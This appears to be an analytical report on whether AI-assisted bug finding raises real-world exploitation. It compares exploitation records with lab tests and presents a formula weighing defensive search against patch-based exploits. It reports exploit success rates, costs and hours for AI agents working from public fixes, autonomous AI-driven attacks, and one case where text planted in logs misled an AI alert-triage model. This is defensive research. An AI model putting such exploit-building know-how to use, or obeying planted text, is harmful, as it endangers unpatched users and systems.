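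Google's researchers attribute the rise to fast, targeted use of dangerous flaws rather than to a large number of zero-days. Greig quotes the group as suggesting that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read advisories than to search for new flaws. The earlier zero-day counts also show no surge. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025.

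Known flaws dominate the reports from late 2026 too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work on their own. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that both state-backed and criminal groups have adopted such tools. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that one of these tools exploited flaws without human input, but that the flaws already had patches.

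On 3 November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a surge in discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. On 24 November, however, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attacks used no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent because ready-made attack programs can now run on cheap open models. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, says some caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

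The two NCSC statements are compatible because attackers can hit many more organisations through the same old flaws, which raises the number of attacks without adding entries to a catalogue of exploited flaws.

There is at least one good case of AI helping criminals with a new flaw. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The criminals planned to use it widely, but their own mistakes probably got in the way, and the tool's makers released a patch after Google warned them. The evidence for AI's role is indirect and includes a severity score that a model seems to have made up.

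### Which software did attackers hit?

A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in content management systems, the programs that run websites. Many were in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons written by third parties. Attackers also kept exploiting firewalls, routers and other devices at the edge of company networks, from most of the large manufacturers. Twenty-eight flaws were in tools for building and running AI systems. Attackers exploited one of these tools, LangFlow, to steal login credentials and install cryptocurrency miners.

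Part of the WordPress share comes from how closely people watch WordPress. Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to three WordPress security companies that began issuing many more CVE records for plugins. An attack on an obscure plugin can now be recorded under a CVE number, which may not exist for a flaw in an equally obscure program elsewhere.

These targets have little in common with the browsers and operating systems in the laboratory tests. Many are directly exposed to the internet, so an attacker can reach them without waiting for somebody to open a web page, and their owners often have to install updates themselves.

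So far, attackers have exploited AI-found flaws at about the same rate as flaws overall. By July, VulnCheck had matched 1,061 CVE records to AI-assisted discovery and found attacks on 14 of them (1.3%). One of those 14 was among the 126 published records for Anthropic's findings. This is some evidence that defenders' searches weren't helping attackers on a large scale, though many of the flaws were only months old and the strongest open-weight models came later.

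### Why don't the records match the laboratory?

There are four main explanations, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Attackers are slow to adopt AI | Attacks become faster and more numerous as cheap models and ready-made tools spread |
| Records are late or incomplete | Decoys and investigators see a rise before CISA's catalogue does, and later additions fill in 2026 |
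| Attackers are short of something other than exploits | Cheaper exploits change the timing little, but automating the rest of an attack produces more victims |
| Defenders are keeping pace | Attempts rise, successful break-ins don't, and users install fixes sooner |

Attackers may have been slow to adopt AI for building exploits, even though Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now uses it in some way. Using a chatbot to write a convincing email is very different from running agents that build exploits. The rise the NCSC reported began in September, soon after GLM-5.3 appeared, which is consistent with attackers having waited for cheap, capable models. Lbath and colleagues' timing series stops just before then, so it can't yet confirm or refute this explanation.

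Gaps in the records alone don't explain the flat results. VulnCheck, which covers much more than CISA, also found early exploitation steady. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 for its 2024 and 2025 comparison periods. Incomplete records could still hide an increase in secret zero-day attacks, which every catalogue records poorly.

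Some evidence favours defenders. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the median time to fix under coordinated disclosure stayed about the same. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records also fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, although a surge in minor records would lower that ratio even if nobody patched anything. However, Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Fast patching also can't explain why the time to attack stayed flat, because an attack on one unpatched machine is enough for a flaw to be listed as exploited, however quickly everyone else updates.

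The best explanation is that attackers are limited more by the work of carrying out attacks than by a shortage of exploits. If organisations leave three-quarters of known exploited flaws at least partly unfixed, attackers already have plenty of ways in, and a new exploit adds little. Attackers don't always need an exploit, either. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion that began with an exposed access token, and Mandiant found that deceiving people by voice was the second most common way in during 2025, after exploits. Attackers still have to choose targets, move through each network and turn the access into money. The PaperCut attacker, for example, had taken over the whole Windows network at only 12 of the victims.

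AI agents can do more of that work too. IT Pro reports that in one case attackers used them to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials, all in under six hours. Lbath and colleagues cite a September report from Gambit Security on agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. At that price, even small organisations become worth attacking, often through flaws for which a fix has been available for years. This change would not appear in the timing series at all, because they record nothing after the first victim.

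## Which feature matters most for a given project?

A public fix helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it, so a project that is good at finding and fixing bugs can endanger users who update slowly. Combining the features in one formula shows when this happens.

### A formula for the average user

Suppose a program has $N$ bugs, and five shares describe what happens to them:

- $a$ is the share that attackers find by themselves.
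- $d$ is the share that defenders find.
- $f$ is the share of defenders' finds that maintainers fix.
- $u$ is the share of users who have updated when attackers strike.
- $r$ is the share of public fixes that attackers can turn into an exploit.

Maintainers fix $N \cdot df$ of the bugs. Attackers hold a share $a$ of the rest, and can use those against everyone. They can use a share $r$ of the fixed bugs, but only against people who haven't updated. If all these shares are independent, the number of bugs usable against the average user is

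$$N\,[\,a(1-df) + r \cdot df \cdot (1-u)\,]$$

Without any defensive search, it would be $N \cdot a$. Searching helps the average user if $r(1-u)$ is smaller than $a$, or

$$u > 1 - \frac{a}{r}$$

Surprisingly, neither $d$ nor $f$ appears in this condition. They determine how much difference the search makes, but not whether it helps or harms.

The formula assumes that $r$ is larger than $a$, because a fix tells attackers where to look. It also leaves out fixed bugs that attackers had found themselves but couldn't have exploited by using the fix. Including them would change the results below only slightly.

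### Three invented profiles

Suppose a codebase has $N = 100$ bugs. Attackers can find a fraction $a = 0.3$ of them on their own, and defenders can find and fix a fraction $d = 0.8$. By studying the patches, attackers can learn to exploit a fraction $r = 0.8$ of the fixed bugs against users who haven't updated. Without defensive search, attackers could use 30 bugs against anyone. With it, the average user is better off only if more than 62.5% of users have updated.

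| Program | $f$ | $u$ | Usable against the average user | Against someone who has updated | Against someone who hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browser | 0.95 | 0.9 | 13 | 7 | 68 |
| Overloaded library | 0.25 | 0.4 | 34 | 24 | 40 |
| Rarely updated device | 0.7 | 0.05 | 56 | 13 | 58 |

The average browser user is much safer than before, the average library user is slightly worse off, and the average device user faces nearly twice as many usable bugs. In all three cases, everyone who has updated benefits. Browser users who never restart are the worst off, because the browser's maintainers publish the most fixes.

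The library's maintainers still shouldn't ignore bug reports. They can't choose the 30, since other people will search their code anyway. Mosk studied outside researchers after 13 large US firms got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Part of the 57% drop may continue an earlier decline, but better searching at large companies probably means more reports for everyone else.

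### Changing one input at a time

Each column of the next table moves one input halfway to its best possible value. For example, the library's $f$ rises from 0.25 to 0.625, which is halfway to 1. The columns for $r$ and $N$ cut those inputs in half.

| Program | Now | Better search ($d$) | More fixes ($f$) | More updating ($u$) | Fewer exploitable fixes ($r$) | Fewer bugs ($N$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
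| Browser | 13 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Library | 34 | 34 | 39 | 29 | 29 | 17 |
| Device | 56 | 59 | 61 | 34 | 34 | 28 |

Fixing more bugs makes the library's average user worse off, because most users haven't updated by the time attackers attack. If the library improves both $f$ and $u$, the number falls to 27, which is lower than if it improves only $u$. An overloaded project therefore needs both more maintainer time and faster updates.

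Memory-safe languages reduce $N$ and can also reduce $r$, while sandboxes and protective memory managers reduce only $r$. Halving $r$ has the same effect as halving the share of users who haven't updated. Reducing $r$ is therefore especially useful for the device, because its maker can build in a sandbox before selling it but can't make owners install updates.

### What if attackers find more bugs themselves?

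Searching helps the average user only when $a$ exceeds $r(1-u)$, which is 8% for the browser, 48% for the library and 76% for the device.

| Share of bugs attackers find themselves | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive search | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Browser | 8 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
| Library | 18 | 34 | 58 | 74 |
| Device | 47 | 56 | 69 | 78 |

As attackers get better at finding bugs, the case for defensive search becomes stronger, even for the device. Nobody becomes safer, but the risk grows faster if defenders leave bugs unfound than if they search for them.

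AI may raise $r$ before it raises $a$, since working from a fix is easier than finding a bug without one. As an invented example, suppose that before AI, $a$ was 0.05 and $r$ was 0.2, so 75% of users had to update in time. If $r$ jumps to 0.8 first, the required share rises to 94%, then falls to 62.5% once $a$ reaches 0.3. Defensive search could therefore be most harmful while attackers can exploit fixes easily but still find few bugs themselves.

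### How high is r in practice?

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview built exploits from 44% of the Firefox fixes and 38% of the Windows ones. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) got a similar result for Android with models that anyone can use. They started with 152 known Linux kernel flaws and the public fix for each. The models triggered 38 of the flaws from an ordinary Android app, and for 17 of those (45%) they built exploits that took full control of the system. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of the models' work and cost $321. On actual Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. A real attacker would first have to get the malicious app onto the phone.

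These tests suggest that 0.4 is a better estimate of $r$ than 0.8 for well-protected software, at least when an attacker uses one model with a limited budget. With $r = 0.4$ and $a = 0.3$, only 25% of users need to have updated, so defensive search slightly helps the library's average user but still harms the device's. But $a$ may be much lower than 0.3. If it were 0.057, RAND's yearly estimate for rediscovery, 86% of users would need to have updated. The value of $a$ is the biggest uncertainty in the formula because nobody has measured it for AI-equipped attackers.

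Even users who install every update immediately can't get fixes for Android's copy of the Linux kernel in time. Shehada and Qian found that fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Pixel phones. That median covers eight fixes that arrived during the study, so it leaves out the slowest ones. On the day Google released them, 64% of the Pixel system versions examined contained at least one of the studied flaws that already had a public CVE record. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins. Until a fix reaches a phone, $u$ is zero for the phone's owner, and publishing the Linux fix helps that owner only if attackers would have found more than 45% of such bugs themselves.

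### What does the formula leave out?

The formula applies to a single moment, but $u$ changes every day. In Anthropic's Windows test, $u$ would still have been zero when all eight exploits were ready, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, and about 0.9 a week later. With the browser's other values, 68 bugs would be usable at the first value of $u$ and 13 at the second. If half of users update within 27 days, as with the silent updates that Nappa and colleagues measured, $u$ takes 38 days to pass 62.5%. For $u$ to pass 62.5% within one day, half of users would have to update in the first 17 hours.

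Finding more bugs can also lower $f$. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a situation in which developers keep adding bugs, staff can fix only a limited number at a time, and overloaded staff get worse at choosing what to fix first. If the library's maintainers can fix only 20 bugs, showing them 80 instead of 20 changes which ones they fix but not how many.

Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. Doubling the capacity to fix bugs left a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Yet the paper's abstract says that weakening connections can work better than faster fixing in networks dominated by a few hubs, like the one simulated. The values don't come from a real organisation, so the ranking is weak evidence either way.

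AI can increase the number of exploits even when it speeds up attackers and defenders equally. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), there are 2.06 exploits per unit of time without AI, 8.24 if AI makes both sides four times faster, and 13.23 if it helps only attackers. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, attackers already using a flaw attract others, so people who update last face more attackers than people who update early.

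$N$ may also grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expected AI to increase both the amount and the complexity of software that defenders have to protect.

Finally, the formula counts bugs that attackers could use, but they don't use most of them. In Mosk's study, firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures compared with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The increase was about 36 disclosures per firm per month. Compared with 26 other large firms, the number of flaws exploited within three months of disclosure didn't change noticeably, even though the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. Attacks should have risen as well if attackers exploited every fix they could.

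Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of attacks but are too small to rule out a moderate rise. The comparison with the 26 firms also covers only flaws published by May 2026, before the strongest open-weight models came out. If attackers already have more exploits than they can use, the formula overstates the harm from extra fixes.

### How does this compare with earlier models?

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled bug-finding and patching separately. In their model of bug-finding, the number of new vulnerabilities found in week $t$ is

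$$C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the starting rate and a larger $\alpha$ means that finds dry up sooner. They took $\alpha$ to be about 0.4 for a crowd of people in a bug bounty programme, and 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers. With their values and an $\alpha$ of 3, a fuzzer finds about 43 vulnerabilities altogether, nearly all in the first two months. The crowd finds about 97 in the first year and is still finding one every two weeks after ten years.

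Lohn and Jackson concluded that faster tools help defenders, who can run them until they find nothing new before releasing a program. More creative tools might do more harm than good, because they would keep finding vulnerabilities in programs already in use. The three profiles suggest that whether they do depends on the project. If a creative tool raises $a$ from 0.3 to 0.6 and $d$ from 0.8 to 0.95, the browser stays at 13 usable bugs, while the library goes from 34 to 57 and the device from 56 to 71.

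Their patching model uses historical delays to estimate how many computers are unpatched while an exploit exists. It covers vulnerabilities that became public before they had a patch, about 22% of the total. The share of exploitable computers peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. In a brief with the same title, Lohn and Jackson (2022) shortened the delays. Writing patches instantly lowered the peak by about 13%, while installing them five times faster instead lowered it by about 25%. When both exploits and patches were instant, 30% more computers were exposed on day 100 than with the historical delays, because people still took as long to install the patches.

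In both Lohn and Jackson's model and the formula here, installing patches matters more than writing them. Writing more patches can do harm under the formula, because attackers often learn about a flaw from its fix, but not in Lohn and Jackson's model, which covers only flaws that attackers already know about.

### Five real kinds of software

Real projects don't come with exact values for these inputs, but it is possible to compare them roughly:

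| | Firefox | curl | Linux kernel | Android phones | Home routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of bugs ($N$) | Large, much of it C++ | Small, written in C, only Low-severity finds in recent scans | Very large, mostly C | Large, with far fewer memory errors than in 2019 | Often written without memory safety |
| Capacity to fix them ($f$) | Paid staff, 423 security fixes in one month | Small team with too many reports to assess | Many developers, but a large backlog | Paid staff who also depend on Linux's fixes | Depends on the manufacturer |
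| Time between public fix and available update | Days | About two days for serious flaws | Depends on the distribution | Median of 181 days for eight kernel fixes | Unknown, and sometimes there is no update |
| Installing updates ($u$) | Automatic, after a restart | Through the systems and products that include curl | Through distributions and devices, usually with a restart | Through the phone's maker | Often by hand |
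| Exploits from known flaws ($r$) | 8 of 18 engine flaws | Unknown | 948 of the 1,724 flaws GPT-6 Cyber could reproduce | 17 of the 38 kernel flaws an app could trigger | Unknown |
| Secrecy | Fixes look like ordinary changes | Only for High and Critical flaws | None for AI-found bugs | Kernel fixes are public long before phones get them | Varies by manufacturer |
| Most useful improvement | Shorter wait before release | More people to assess reports | Faster backports and updates downstream | Taking Linux's fixes sooner | Automatic updates |

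The router column rests on the least evidence. Mosk's data on Chinese manufacturers help a little, because the flaws that attackers exploited there were mostly in routers and cameras. The first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for the firms with access to Mythos Preview. Mosk thinks people just notice attacks on these devices later. If attackers really do wait that long, even automatic updates at the slow 27-day pace would get the fix to about 99% of routers by then.

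### Which remedies have good evidence?

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed remedies by the quality of the evidence for them. A strong grade requires a security benefit in large-scale use, confirmed over several years or by a second organisation. A moderate grade requires any measured result on real software. Results that only the remedy's own vendor has reported don't count towards either grade. One remedy got a strong grade, six got moderate and eight got weak. The second column shows which part of the formula each remedy mainly changes:

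| Remedy | Input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | $N$, $r$ | Strong |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | $N$ | Moderate |
| Scanning your own code | $d$, $f$ | Moderate |
| AI patches with human review | $f$ | Moderate |
| Automatic updates of components | $u$ | Moderate |
| Updates on by default, frequent releases | $u$ | Moderate |
| Sandboxes and similar barriers | $r$ | Moderate |
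| AI-written mathematical proofs | $N$ | Weak |
| Requiring proof with each report | $f$ | Weak |
| Automatic checks of patches | $f$ | Weak |
| Giving programs and users minimal access | $r$ | Weak |
| Isolating systems that can't update | $a$, $r$ | Weak |
| Running several independent versions | $a$, $r$ | Weak |
| AI systems that detect intrusions | Damage after a break-in | Weak |
| Restricting access to AI models | $a$, $r$ | Weak |

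The grades describe how well people have tested each remedy, so a remedy with a weak grade might still work very well. Isolating a device that can't update is probably its best protection, but the only evidence is government advice with no measured results. Two bounty programmes now require proof with each report, but nobody has published what effect this has had.

The evidence for most of the AI-based remedies is weak, and some of the results are discouraging. Running several versions of a program helps only if they don't share bugs, and three AI-written versions achieved 43% of the benefit that independent ones would have had. In one test, AI systems that sort security alerts missed at least 40.4% of the alerts about real attacks. In another, text planted in the logs misled the model. AI patches do better with human review, as maintainers merged 69% of those from one programme.

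Lbath and colleagues found no study that tests any of the 15 remedies against AI-equipped attackers. Firefox's redesigned barrier, which held against Mythos Preview, is a partial exception. A remedy that worked against people could be less effective against AI agents, especially if it relied on attackers running out of patience.

Even a remedy with decent evidence can have too small an effect to change the result. Projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to their components, and only 3% of the updates broke the build, but the other 35% went unused. Based on the Windows data, silent updates might raise $u$ from 0.4 to 0.54 for the overloaded library. That would reduce the usable bugs from 34 to 31, still slightly more than the 30 without any defensive search.
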